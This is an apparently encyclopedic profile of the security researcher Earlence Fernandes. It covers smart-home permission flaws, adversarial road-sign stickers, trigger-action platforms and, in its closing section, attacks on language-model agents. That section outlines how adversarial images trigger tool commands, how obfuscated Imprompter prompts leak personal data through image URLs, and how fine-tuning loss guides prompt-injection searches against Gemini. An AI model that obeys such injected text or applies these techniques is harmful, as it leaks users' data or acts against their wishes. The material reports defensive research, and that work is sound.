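# Earlence Fernandes: a career in computer security, from smart homes to AI agents

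## Pune, Amsterdam and Michigan: phone and smart-home security, to 2017

Earlence Fernandes is a computer-security researcher at the University of California, San Diego. He studies new technologies, usually by working out how an attacker could misuse them and then building something that makes the misuse harder. He started with smartphones, then studied the apps that run internet-connected homes, the image classifiers that read road signs and, more recently, language models that browse, shop and send email on a user's behalf.

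Fernandes earned his first degree, in computer engineering, from the University of Pune in India and worked as a scientific programmer at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, according to IT Brew's *How Earlence Fernandes finds the holes in today's emerging tech*. He finished a PhD under Atul Prakash at the University of Michigan in 2017. That June, the University of Washington Security and Privacy Lab's *Welcome Earlence!* announced his arrival as a postdoctoral researcher. He was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison by October 2019, when he, Rahmati and Feamster published *New Problems and Solutions in IoT Security and Privacy*. He was an assistant professor there until he moved to San Diego in 2022. UC San Diego's *Earlence Fernandes, PhD* still lists him as an assistant professor and includes an award from 2024, while UCSD Profiles' *Earlence Fernandes* listed him as an associate professor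 in August 2026, so he was probably promoted between those dates.

The US National Science Foundation gave Fernandes a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty, in 2022, and Amazon funded him the same year. In 2024 Google gave him an award for a project on giving internet services no more access than they need. UC San Diego's page *Earlence Fernandes* also lists a Facebook research award and best-paper awards at two conferences, IEEE S&P and IEEE SecDev. The Science Museum in London has one of his experimental objects in its permanent collection.

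### Some terms

A few ideas recur throughout this work. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Someone who cleans the stairwell of a block of flats needs a key to the front door but not to the flats. A cleaner who carries all the keys is *overprivileged*, however honest, and anyone who steals them can get in everywhere. A *threat model* is the set of assumptions a designer makes about what an attacker knows, controls and wants. A hotel-room safe, for example, protects against a thieving guest much better than against a manager who has the override code.

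An *access token* is a digital credential that lets one service act on a user's account at another. For example, a calendar app can use a token to read someone's email without learning their password. Many tokens work for anyone who has them.

The remaining terms come from machine learning. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a model misreads it, such as a stop sign with marks that a driver would ignore but that make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. In a *prompt injection*, the model follows text or images as instructions when it should treat them as data. Fernandes gave IT Brew the example of an agent ordering lunch, where something malicious on the restaurant's website takes control of the agent and changes the order from five pizzas to fifteen.

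### From phones to homes

Between 2011 and 2014 Fernandes published with Bruno Crispo, Mauro Conti and Giovanni Russello on access control in Android, Google's phone operating system. Access control determines which data and parts of the device each app can use. In his profile on The Conversation, written when he was a PhD student, he listed Android, Windows Phone and operating-system security as earlier research and smart homes as his current interest.

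Moving from phones to smart homes was a small change, because smart-home companies had begun to copy the phone makers by opening their products to outside developers and using permissions to limit what the resulting apps could do. Fernandes began to examine one of these platforms in the OSTech group at Microsoft Research. His co-authors were Jaeyeon Jung of Microsoft Research and Prakash.

### The SmartThings study

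*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, by Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, examined Samsung's SmartThings platform. Its apps, called SmartApps, could operate door locks, lights, sirens and sensors. The apps ran on the company's servers, and a hub in the house communicated with the devices by radio. The researchers chose SmartThings in part because it had 521 apps, against 204 for the nearest rival. Earlier researchers had broken individual gadgets and radio protocols, but this team studied the programming framework underneath the apps. They reasoned that a company can patch a bug but can hardly redesign a framework once hundreds of apps depend on it.

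SmartThings divided access into bundles called capabilities. The lock capability covered locking, unlocking and reading the state of the door, and the battery capability covered only the charge level. An app requested capabilities, and when installing the app, the owner chose from a list of devices that supported them.

This arrangement gave apps too much access in two ways. First, the bundles were coarse, so an app that needed the lock command to lock a door automatically also got the unlock command. Second, choosing a device gave the app access to all of its functions. An owner who let a battery monitor check a door lock's charge also let it open the door and change the entry codes, with no notice of this on the screen. Even careful developers could not avoid the problem, because the framework granted access one whole device at a time.

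Counting the affected apps was hard because the researchers could neither inspect Samsung's servers nor watch apps run on them. But many developers shared their source code, and in July 2015 the team downloaded it for 499 of the 521 apps, along with all 132 device handlers (the programs the platform uses to communicate with each kind of device). The official documentation described 66 commands across the platform's 64 capabilities, but the team found 93 by getting SmartThings' own compiling system to list what each capability contained. They then wrote a tool that collected every command and attribute used in an app's source code and subtracted those from what the app had requested. They also compared the capabilities each app received with those it used.

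By the first measure, at least 276 apps, or 55%, were overprivileged because of coarse bundles. By the second, 213 apps, or 43%, gained entire capabilities they did not use. An app could count toward both figures, so they cannot be added together. For the second count, Fernandes and colleagues could not tell from source code which lock or lamp an owner would attach. They assumed the device handlers with the fewest capabilities, which keeps the number low.

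Earlier research had found that about a third of 940 Android apps were overprivileged, and that developer confusion was a main cause. Here the cause was mostly the framework, and 68 apps relied on access they had never requested. One of them, Gentle Wake Up, slowly brightened the lights in the morning and also changed their colour if the lamps supported it. If Samsung had simply removed the extra access, apps like this would have lost features.

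The way devices announced changes was also insecure. A lock or a smoke detector sent out a message, called an event, and apps responded to it. Any app with any access to a device could read all of its events, and for the standard lock these included the entry codes in plain text. Apps could not check where an event came from.

The team demonstrated four attacks that exploited these flaws. One used an existing app, meant only to lock and unlock doors, to plant the team's own entry code. This required an access token for the victim's home, which the team could get through a carelessly built companion phone app if the victim clicked a link. The attack worked because the framework had given the app the power to set codes, which the app had never requested. Another attack used a battery monitor app that requested only battery access but read the door codes as the owner programmed them and texted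 them to the attacker. The last two used apps with no capabilities. One forged an event to switch off the "vacation mode" that makes an empty house look occupied, and the other set off a siren with a false report of carbon monoxide. Years later Fernandes told IT Brew that he still uses only physical keys, though he accepts a video doorbell because nobody can get into a house through it.

Three of the four attacks work only if somebody installs a malicious app, so the researchers surveyed 22 SmartThings users about a hypothetical battery monitor without mentioning security. Seventeen were interested in installing it, and 20 would have let it monitor the door lock. Only three thought it could send their door codes elsewhere, even though 12 of the 22 had more than six years' experience as professional programmers. Agreeing to a hypothetical app carries no risk, however, and Fernandes and colleagues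 wrote that only a field study could show whether people would really install one.

People in security disagreed about how much this mattered. The IEEE symposium where the team presented the work in 2016 gave it the Distinguished Practical Paper Award. Hackers also nominated it for "Best Junk or Stunt Hack" at the Pwnies, half-joking prizes they award each other, and Pwnie Awards' *The 2016 Pwnie Nominee For Best Junk or Stunt Hack* (2016) made fun of the trickery the attacks required. The criticism is partly fair to the demonstrations, but less so to the count of overprivileged apps, which involved no trickery and described what ordinary owners had already installed.

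The researchers told SmartThings about the flaws on 17 December 2015. The company replied in January that it would strengthen its access tokens by April and consider the other problems in future releases. In April it said a dedicated team was reviewing new and existing apps, looking in particular for ones that ran any command they received from outside. It also planned to tighten least privilege through documentation and "administrative means". SecurityWeek reported that SmartThings had taken steps while playing down the risk. Reviewing apps was a reasonable stopgap and would probably have caught apps like the one in the code-planting attack. It offered less protection against apps like the battery monitor, which the researchers had written to look innocent even to someone reading its source code. The reviews also didn't change the practice of granting apps access device by device.

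The study measured what apps could do and gave no evidence that any developer was abusing their excess privileges. The 22 missing apps existed only in compiled form, a significant gap because roughly a quarter of the apps in the main store, which owners browsed from their phones, had no published source. The tool also made mistakes because it could not follow apps that chose their commands while running. The team checked 26 of those by hand and found only two overprivileged. The team did not examine the security of Samsung's servers or the hub's own software.

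Fernandes and colleagues proposed splitting the bundles into smaller ones, with commands grouped by risk. Turning an oven on at the wrong time can start a fire, while turning it off may only ruin a meal, so one permission should not cover both. But finer permissions mean more questions for the owner, and people are bad at answering them. *Security Implications of Permission Models in Smart-Home Application Frameworks*, by Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, later surveyed the permission models of SmartThings and three competitors.

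### FlowFence

Even a permission that exactly matches an app's needs controls only whether the app can access certain data. After that, the owner has to trust the app. In slides for a 2017 talk, *IoT Security What, Why, How*, Fernandes called permissions useful only as a "first line of defense" for connected devices.

An app that recognises faces at the front door and unlocks it for people it knows needs access to the camera and the lock. It also needs the internet to notify the owner when the state of the door changes. With those three permissions, the app can also send pictures of visitors to a stranger. The owner would like to let camera data reach the lock but not the internet, and a list of permissions cannot express that rule. Information flow control can enforce it by labelling data by its source or sensitivity and restricting where data with each label may go.

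In *FlowFence*, Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues (2016) built such a system for the home hub. The developer splits an app into two parts. Functions that use sensitive data run in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. The rest of the app handles only sealed references to the data. It can pass a reference from one sandboxed function to another, but it cannot open the reference or check the data's size or type. Otherwise, ordinary code could test the hidden value and reveal it by acting differently depending on the result.

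In the door app, the camera's software labels each picture "camera", and the lock's software labels its reports "door state". A recognition function receives a picture and a door-state report. FlowFence unseals both inside a clean sandbox and gives the sandbox both labels, because anything the function produces might depend on either input. When the function asks to open the door, FlowFence passes the command on after confirming that there are approved routes to the lock from both "camera" and "door state". A second function receives only the door's state and may send it over the internet. If the developer hid a third function that tried to send the picture over the internet, FlowFence would block the request, because that function's sandbox would carry the "camera" label and there is no approved route from "camera" to the internet. A component like this, which checks every requested action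 against a policy before it runs, is called a reference monitor.

FlowFence tracks what enters and leaves a function, but not what happens in between. This keeps the overhead low, and it let the team protect an app built on Qualcomm's face-recognition software without having the source code. But if a developer puts unrelated tasks into one function, the app gathers unnecessary labels, and FlowFence may block a harmless result.

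The team moved three existing apps onto a prototype, with an Android phone standing in for the hub. Their headline figure, one of the better results, is a 4.9% increase in the time taken to recognise a face and unlock the door, from 841 to 882 milliseconds with five faces on file. Enrolling a new face took 15.5% longer, and an app that turns on the lights when the owner comes home slowed from 160 to 270 milliseconds, because starting a sandbox adds proportionally more time to a short job. A heart-rate monitor's performance barely changed. Few people would notice an extra tenth of a second before the lights come on, so the burden on developers may matter more. The apps grew from 232 lines of code to 332 on average, and a programmer new to FlowFence spent five days converting all three. It is hard to tell from this how larger apps would fare.

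FlowFence still relied on the owner's judgement. When an app requests a route that the maker of the data source has not already allowed, the owner has to decide whether to approve it, and Fernandes and colleagues conceded that owners may approve the wrong ones. A malicious function could also leak a little information through the time it takes to finish. More basically, the threat model covers apps that leak data. It fits the battery monitor well but the false carbon monoxide alarm much less well, because there the harm came from a forged message and no secret left the house.

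Other researchers took up parts of the problem. Jia, Chen and colleagues worked with Fernandes and Prakash on *ContexIoT* (2017), which tied permission to the circumstances of a request, so an owner could allow an action in one situation and refuse it in another. *Securing IoT Apps with Fine-grained Control of Information Flows* (2018) extended FlowFence to sensitive data in an app's user interface.

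In the year Fernandes left Michigan, he, Rahmati and colleagues (2017) tried, in *Internet of Things Security Research*, to separate the problems that established security principles could already solve from those that needed new ones. Least privilege and information flow control were both decades old, and much of the smart-home work adapted them to a new kind of machine. His slides from that year also listed a less familiar difficulty, that robots and self-driving vehicles had begun to act on the output of machine-learning models.

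## Seattle and Madison: road signs and automation rules, 2017 to 2022

At the University of Washington, Fernandes worked with the security researcher Tadayoshi Kohno on machines that act on the output of vision models. Their best-known result was an adversarial example made by putting a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign.

Researchers had been making adversarial examples since 2013, at first by slightly changing an image's pixels. Those early attacks assumed the attacker could edit the picture after the camera took it. Anyone who can do that to a car has already broken into its computers and has easier ways to cause a crash. A far more realistic assumption is that the attacker can reach only the road sign.

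### The stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) set out to fool a classifier under that restriction. The team included Fernandes and Kohno in Seattle and Fernandes's old supervisor Prakash in Michigan. Their main difficulty was that a sign looks different to a car's camera as the car moves. The sign appears larger as the car approaches, and its angle changes when the road bends or the driver changes lane, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next. The alterations to the sign also have to be large enough for a camera to pick up and in colours that a printer can reproduce, and the attacker cannot alter the background.

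The team therefore photographed signs from different distances and angles, varied the brightness and cropping artificially, and searched for the single pattern that most reliably pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer across all the images. They confined the pattern to patches on the sign's surface. The resulting stickers were visible but looked like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

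The researchers built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN recognised 17 common American signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained the second, GTSRB-CNN, on a German collection, replacing its stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to experiment on. GTSRB-CNN's accuracy was 95.7%.

In the laboratory, LISA-CNN classified the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 camera positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The margin was sometimes small. From one angle, it gave the speed limit 37% confidence and the stop sign 31%. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering worked from only two thirds of the positions. The team then fixed a phone camera to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame of the video. LISA-CNN misclassified 84.8% of those frames as the speed limit. The stickers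 worked against GTSRB-CNN in 80% of the laboratory positions and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

The attack was easier because the researchers had full access to the classifiers while designing the stickers and cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, LISA-CNN gave the intended wrong answer 70% of the time and GTSRB-CNN 60%. This was still a safety problem, because LISA-CNN failed to recognise a stop sign in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%.

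### The dispute over detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the sticker experiment revealed little about cars because it tested a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. A car needs a detector, which finds the objects in a street scene, draws a box around each one and labels it. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), the group had already reported its own failed attempts to fool a detector. It then ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary stop signs.

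Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping. Cutting a sign out neatly and shrinking it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the differences in distance and angle, so the pattern doesn't have to work across them. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the sign may sit anywhere inside one, and the detector can also use the surroundings as evidence. The group claimed only that nobody had yet built an object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. The exchange was friendly, and the road-sign team supplied high-resolution videos and commented on the draft.

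The criticism was right about those signs, but new ones soon overtook it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, designed patterns that also had to work when the sign moved around the picture or rotated. They made the patterns smoother too, because fine speckle was lost at a distance. They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, designing both against YOLO and then showing the same videos to Faster R-CNN. These are the shares of video frames in which each detector missed the stop sign:

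| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Physical objects could fool detectors, though much less reliably outdoors and on a detector the attacker had not designed for. The recordings began only 30 feet from the sign. A car traveling at 30 mph cannot stop in that distance, so the videos left out the stretch of road where detection matters most. The researchers noted that they had tested detectors in isolation, while a car combines many predictions before it acts.

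They also tried the reverse, using stickers to make YOLO detect nonexistent stop signs on a cupboard and an office wall. This worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They had spent less time on this and called the results preliminary.

### Tests on real cars

Other researchers tested altered signs on commercial vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. For a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them on the roof of a car park past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs.

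Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, including the stickers from the 2018 detector study. They designed the attacks against two public detectors and tested them on the signs each car could recognise, running each of the 30 combinations three times. The attacks failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. One of those two was the sticker attack that Fernandes had worked on. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were tested on models they weren't designed against.

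A likely reason is that three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it. When the researchers showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on, the car still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment of the approach. If the approach consists of *m* short intervals and the attack succeeds in each with probability *x*, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is *x*ᵐ, while the chance of making a false sign appear at least once is 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. With five intervals and *x* at one half, the attacker would hide a sign about 3% of the time and make a false one appear about 97% of the time.

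Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to the 2018 stickers, using measurements on the detector that the stickers were designed for. The stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%, but the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was only 6.6%. The true figure may be higher, because the formula treats the intervals as independent, while a sticker that works at one moment will often work at the next.

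Storage does not fully explain the results either. The one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, while the car on which an attack succeeded did store them. With only four cars, it is hard to tell why, but the results suggest that hiding a sign from a commercial car is much harder than the early percentages implied. The arithmetic also suggests that false signs are the greater danger, although Wang and colleagues did not test those on the cars.

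After moving to Wisconsin, Fernandes worked on an attack that uses flickering light and leaves no mark on the object. Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row. If a lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, different rows catch different light and the picture comes out striped. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) computed flicker patterns whose stripes made a standard classifier mislabel objects, such as labeling a coffee mug as perfume. The attack produced the chosen label up to 84% of the time. It depended on the camera's settings and worked best with exposures shorter than 1/750 of a second, because longer ones blur the stripes together. The attacker has to control a lamp that shines on the object, but can switch the effect off at will.

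### One rule and its tokens

Meanwhile, Fernandes continued his work on least privilege. The SmartThings study had found apps with too much access within a single home. The same problem arises for millions of people at once on trigger-action platforms, online services that run users' rules ("if this happens, do that") across their accounts and devices. The best known is IFTTT ("If This Then That"), which had 11 million users and 54 million rules by 2018.

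To set up the rule "if there is a smoke alarm, turn off my oven" on the IFTTT platform, a user connects an alarm account and an oven account, and each company gives IFTTT an access token. When the alarm goes off, the alarm company's service notifies IFTTT, which uses the oven token to send the command. The token works whether or not the alarm has gone off, so anyone who steals it can send the oven any command it allows at any time. Because IFTTT keeps the tokens of all its users, one break-in exposes them all. Fernandes and colleagues later called such services a "gold mine of tokens".

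Many of the tokens were also overprivileged. In *Decoupled-IFTTT*, Fernandes and Rahmati (2017) found such tokens in 75% of IFTTT's channels, which connect it to outside services. For example, IFTTT offered no rule for deleting files from Google Drive because that seemed too dangerous, but its Google Drive token could still delete them. Other tokens could turn off a home's video surveillance or replace the software on a connected chip.

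Even if each token allowed fewer actions, a thief who stole one for an oven could still turn the oven off at any time. *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a platform should be able to perform an action only if the user had made a rule for it and the trigger had actually just occurred. The platform should also be unable to alter the trigger's data without being detected.

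Their design moves the powerful credentials to an app on the user's phone. When the user creates the oven rule, the phone obtains a token that permits only turning off the oven as part of that rule, and gives it to the platform. When smoke appears, the alarm service sends the platform a signed, timestamped message. The platform forwards this with its token, and the oven service checks both before turning off the oven. An attacker who broke into the platform's servers could then turn off ovens only in homes where an alarm had just gone off, as the owners' rules already required.

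The phone obtains the narrow tokens automatically, so users approve each service once, as before. In tests, the extra checks added less than 15 milliseconds to a rule and reduced the number of rules the platform could run in a given time by 2.5%. The slowdown is small, but every alarm and oven company would have to change its service. The team wrote a library that reduced this change to one line of code, though companies still have little reason to make it. The design also would not stop a compromised platform from failing to pass on the alarm.

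### Keeping the data from the platform

Even if a platform cannot misuse a user's oven, it can still read the user's email. Fernandes took up this problem at Wisconsin with his colleague Rahul Chatterjee, the researcher Yunang Chen and Andrei Sabelfeld of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Data Privacy in Trigger-Action Systems* (Chen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that texts the user the sender and subject line of any incoming email containing the word "confidential". An ordinary platform has to receive every email to run that rule. The group found that 61% of the rules people had installed on IFTTT started from private information of this kind.

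Their system, eTAP, uses a cryptographic technique called a garbled circuit to let the platform run the rule without being able to read the email. The user's phone first turns the rule into a network of simple logical operations, in which random labels stand for ones and zeros, and sends it to the platform. When an email arrives, the mail service replaces its bits with the matching labels. The platform can run the labels through the network to get a result, but can't determine which labels represent ones and which represent zeros. It passes the result to the texting service, which can decode it, check that nobody has tampered with it and send the text.

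This protection adds much more overhead than the signatures did. Across ten existing rules, eTAP increased the delay by an average of 70 milliseconds, or 55%, and reduced the number of rules the platform could run in a given time by 59%. Few users would notice the delay, but a company would need more than twice as many servers for the same work. The phone also has to keep making new circuits because each is safe to use only once. Chen and colleagues estimated that an average user's phone would transfer 61.7 MB a day, about as much as uploading a minute of high-definition video.

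The system could handle all of IFTTT's 500 most popular rules and 93.4% of the rules that involve computation on Zapier, a rival platform aimed at businesses. The IFTTT figure is less certain than it looks because IFTTT does not publish the code in its rules, so the researchers worked out what each rule probably did from its title, description and the services it connected.

eTAP also hides what a message contains but not the fact that one arrived. With the rule "if I leave home, turn off the Wi-Fi", the platform learns that the house is empty as soon as it hears from the phone. Such rules made up only 0.9% of those installed, though a burglar would find them more useful than most email. And the design trusts the phone completely, on the reasoning that someone who wants millions of people's data will attack the platform rather than millions of phones.

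A simpler approach is to send the platform less data. The group presented a design for this, called data minimization, at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. It applies the principle of least privilege to data instead of commands, determining from each rule what data is needed. For example, a rule that texts the user the subject line of each new email does not use the body or attachments, so the platform need not receive them. The platform still works with ordinary text, which avoids the overhead of garbled circuits, but it can read whatever data the rule uses.

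Users seem to want something similar. In focus groups for *Tapping into Privacy* (2023), a study of people's concerns about these platforms, one participant wanted an app to see inside the fridge only while the app was in use. Another suggested that a location rule could rely only on whether the phone was on the home Wi-Fi.

### SkillFence

Voice assistants created a different problem, because the user's command could be misunderstood. Outside developers can add apps, called skills, to Amazon's Alexa, and a dishonest developer can give a skill a name that sounds like a bank's. A customer who asks for the bank may then reach the impostor instead. Fernandes and colleagues had listed this as an open problem in 2019.

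Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) built *SkillFence*, a browser extension that uses a person's web and phone activity as evidence of which skill they meant, instead of trying to improve the speech recognition. Someone who regularly visits a bank's website, for example, probably wants that bank's skill and not one with a similar name. In tests with data from 116 people, SkillFence secured 90.83% of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of 19.83%.

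The extension lets through about one in five of the skills it should stop. That is a high rate for a security check, though an assistant without the extension has no such check. The extension also needs access to much of its user's online activity. The approach is attractive because even an impostor with a perfect sound-alike name can't control the victim's browsing history.

### Whether tricking a robot is hacking

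The road signs also raised a legal question, which Fernandes and Kohno took up with Ryan Calo, a law professor at Washington. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who get into a computer without authorisation or damage one by sending it harmful code or information. Somebody who puts stickers on a stop sign never touches the car's computer. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked whether the Act still covers this, and concluded that the answer was unclear.

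They imagined the founder of a driverless-car company who learns from an engineer how to make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign. He takes his own fleet off the road and defaces signs near a competitor's plant, and one of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign and injures someone. A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted "information" to the car through the sign and so endangered the public. Courts have read the Act broadly when safety was at stake, as in *United States v. Mitra*, where it covered a man who jammed a police dispatch station with a radio signal.

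The defence could reply that the founder bypassed no security measure and that the car's camera was looking at signs, as its makers intended. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler had found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court declined to treat this as hacking because he had not bypassed any protection.

Calo and colleagues worried about the consequences of a conviction, even though it might seem the obviously right result. Make-up that defeats facial recognition works on the same principle as the altered sign. If altering the sign counts as hacking, then a traveller who wears such make-up at an airport to avoid being recognised by the government's cameras may be a hacker too. Physical harm does not cleanly distinguish the two cases, because the Act does not always require harm when the computer belongs to the government. Even if the Act did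 not cover the founder's conduct, he would presumably face other charges for the injury and the vandalism.

The question also affected the researchers' own work, because the Act had no exception for security research. A broad reading could have exposed people who test real systems to prosecution or a lawsuit. A narrow reading might have led companies to conclude that they had no duty to make their models hard to fool. Calo and colleagues acknowledged this tension and recommended that Congress clarify the Act and exempt research into the resilience of AI systems. They also suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could treat a product that is too easy to trick as an unfair business practice, whether or not tricking it counts as hacking.

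## San Diego: attacks on language-model agents, from 2022

Soon after Fernandes moved to San Diego, companies began connecting language models to email, calendars and web browsers. A tricked agent can delete email directly, while a tricked image classifier only gives a wrong label, which does harm if a machine acts on it. His group still used computers to search for altered inputs, as it had with the road signs, and tested the results on real products where possible.

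Such a search needs a score that shows whether each change to the input helped. The usual score is the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model will write what the attacker wants. The loss falls as *p* rises. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate the loss and estimate which changes would lower it. But many companies keep their weights secret, so much of the San Diego work was about how an attacker could get a useful score without them.

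### Images that trigger tools

To use a tool, an agent writes a command in a fixed format. Software around the model recognises the format, runs the command and hides it from the user. In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for images that would make a model write commands the attacker chose. The first author, Xiaohan Fu, was a doctoral student at San Diego.

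In their threat model, the user is honest and the attacker is an outsider who knows the model's weights. The attacker shares the image on social media or puts it on a web page that the agent might read. The image has to look normal, and the model has to keep answering sensibly so that the user notices nothing. The attack also has to work whatever the user asks, so Fu and colleagues optimised each image over many questions, much as the road-sign team had optimised one pattern over many photographs.

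They tested three images and five commands on one open model, LLaMA Adapter. The easiest command was to delete all the user's email. The model wrote it exactly in 90% to 98% of conversations about the image and in 55% to 78% of conversations about something else. Sending a short email worked about as well. With a longer email, success in conversations about the image was 100% for one image, 68% for another and zero for the third. Booking a flight worked at most 44% of the time, and leaking the conversation at most 10%. These figures are the best of three attempts for each image, because results varied widely between runs and an attacker would keep the best one.

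Three graduate students judged whether the model's replies seemed natural. When the questions were about the image, they approved of 37% of the replies with the attack and 48% without it. For other questions, they approved of 77% and 86%. The attack made the replies worse, but many of the normal replies to questions about images also seemed unnatural, so a user might not have suspected anything.

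The team did not test the images on models whose weights the attacker lacked, which left out commercial products. Their argument about defences applied more widely. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that most people would find harmful, but sending an email is normally fine. It is misuse only if the user didn't want it sent, which the model's developer can't know in advance. Fu and colleagues therefore recommended strict authorisation for tool access, much as Fernandes had argued for tighter permissions in smart homes.

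Fernandes also kept working on other technologies. At the WOOT workshop in 2024, he and researchers at Northeastern University showed that an attacker could record the radio signals of a bicycle's wireless gear shifters and replay them to change the rider's gears. At the NDSS conference that year, he, Kohno and others examined client-side scanning, in which a phone checks its owner's pictures against a list of illegal images. They found that someone able to tamper with the list could use people's phones to watch a chosen place.

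### Imprompter

The next attack on agents used text and worked on commercial chatbots. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a job applicant who finds a prompt online that supposedly improves cover letters. It looks like gibberish, but she pastes it into the chat with her letter. The reply is empty, so she gives up and tries another prompt. Meanwhile, the agent has picked out her name, contact details and other personal information and put them in the web address of an invisible image. Her browser sends the information to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

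Text is harder to optimise than an image because a pixel can change slightly, while a word can only be swapped for another. The command also had to differ each time because it contained whatever personal details the user had typed. The team used the loss to choose promising swaps and steered the search towards text that people could not read.

The team attacked two products, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, without access to their weights. It computed the prompts on open models from the same companies, Mistral Nemo and GLM-4-9B, and then tried them on the products. The open models were probably closely related to the ones in the products.

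On LeChat, the prompt triggered the leak in all 25 test conversations, which covered topics such as job and visa applications. About 70% of the items sent were real personal details, and the attack captured about 41% of the personal details in the conversations. The paper's headline figure of nearly 80% for the share of sent items that were real matches the result on the open model. A plain English version of the instruction triggered the leak in only 44% of conversations, so the search had made the prompt more reliable as well as harder to read.

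On ChatGLM, one prompt triggered the tool in 96% of conversations but sent nothing useful. Another triggered it in 92%, and about a third of what it sent was personal information. Daily limits on both products let the team try each prompt only once per conversation. The team entered the prompts through the chat window, so the tests did not measure how well the attack works from a web page or an email, which the threat model also allowed. They tried image versions only on an open model, PaliGemma, because they found no suitable commercial agent.

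Sending data out through an image was already a known technique. In *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the disguise was the new part and that all chat interfaces should lock down such images. The researchers reported the problem to Mistral on 9 September 2024, and the company rated it as medium severity. On 13 September Mistral stopped LeChat from loading external images, and the researchers confirmed that this worked. They told ChatGLM's developers on 18 September, but needed several attempts to get a response. Cluley (2024), in *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data*, reported no evidence that criminals had used the technique.

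Mistral's fix blocked the leak but didn't make the model harder to trick. This approach is sensible for one dangerous tool, and it works against prompts nobody has written yet. It is less attractive for tools that users need, such as a browser, and Fu and colleagues warned that restricting tools makes agents less useful.

### Scores from a fine-tuning service

Imprompter needed an open model similar to the one in the product. Without one, an attacker could try to use the probabilities that some vendors returned with their models' answers, but vendors had begun to withhold most of these. In *Fun-tuning*, Andrey Labunets, Nishit Pandya, Fu and Fernandes in San Diego and Ashish Hooda in Wisconsin found another source of scores that an attacker could use. They presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) in 2025.

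Several companies let developers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. The developer uploads questions with the desired answers, and the service reports the loss to show how training is going. If the training is so slight that the model barely changes, the reported loss is effectively the original model's. An attacker can submit possible injections as training examples and learn which ones bring the model closest to the answer the attacker wants. This requires only a developer account, which most vendors give to anyone.

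The team tested the idea on Google's Gemini, using 40 human-written injections from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests published by Meta. The injections were meant to make a model do things like misreport a document or send the user to a phishing site. The search added short text around each one. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if the model's answer revealed that something had tried to override its instructions. They also ran the search with random numbers in place of the real scores, to check how much the scores helped.

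| Version of the attack | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Success on Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search with random scores | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with fine-tuning scores | 65.3% | 82.0% |

A little under half of the improvement came from trying many variations and keeping the best, and the rest came from the scores. Fine-tuning was free, so the whole set of attacks cost less than $10, but each injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. The attack was weakest at directing users to a fake password-reset page, where it succeeded about 20% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 10% on 1.5 Flash.

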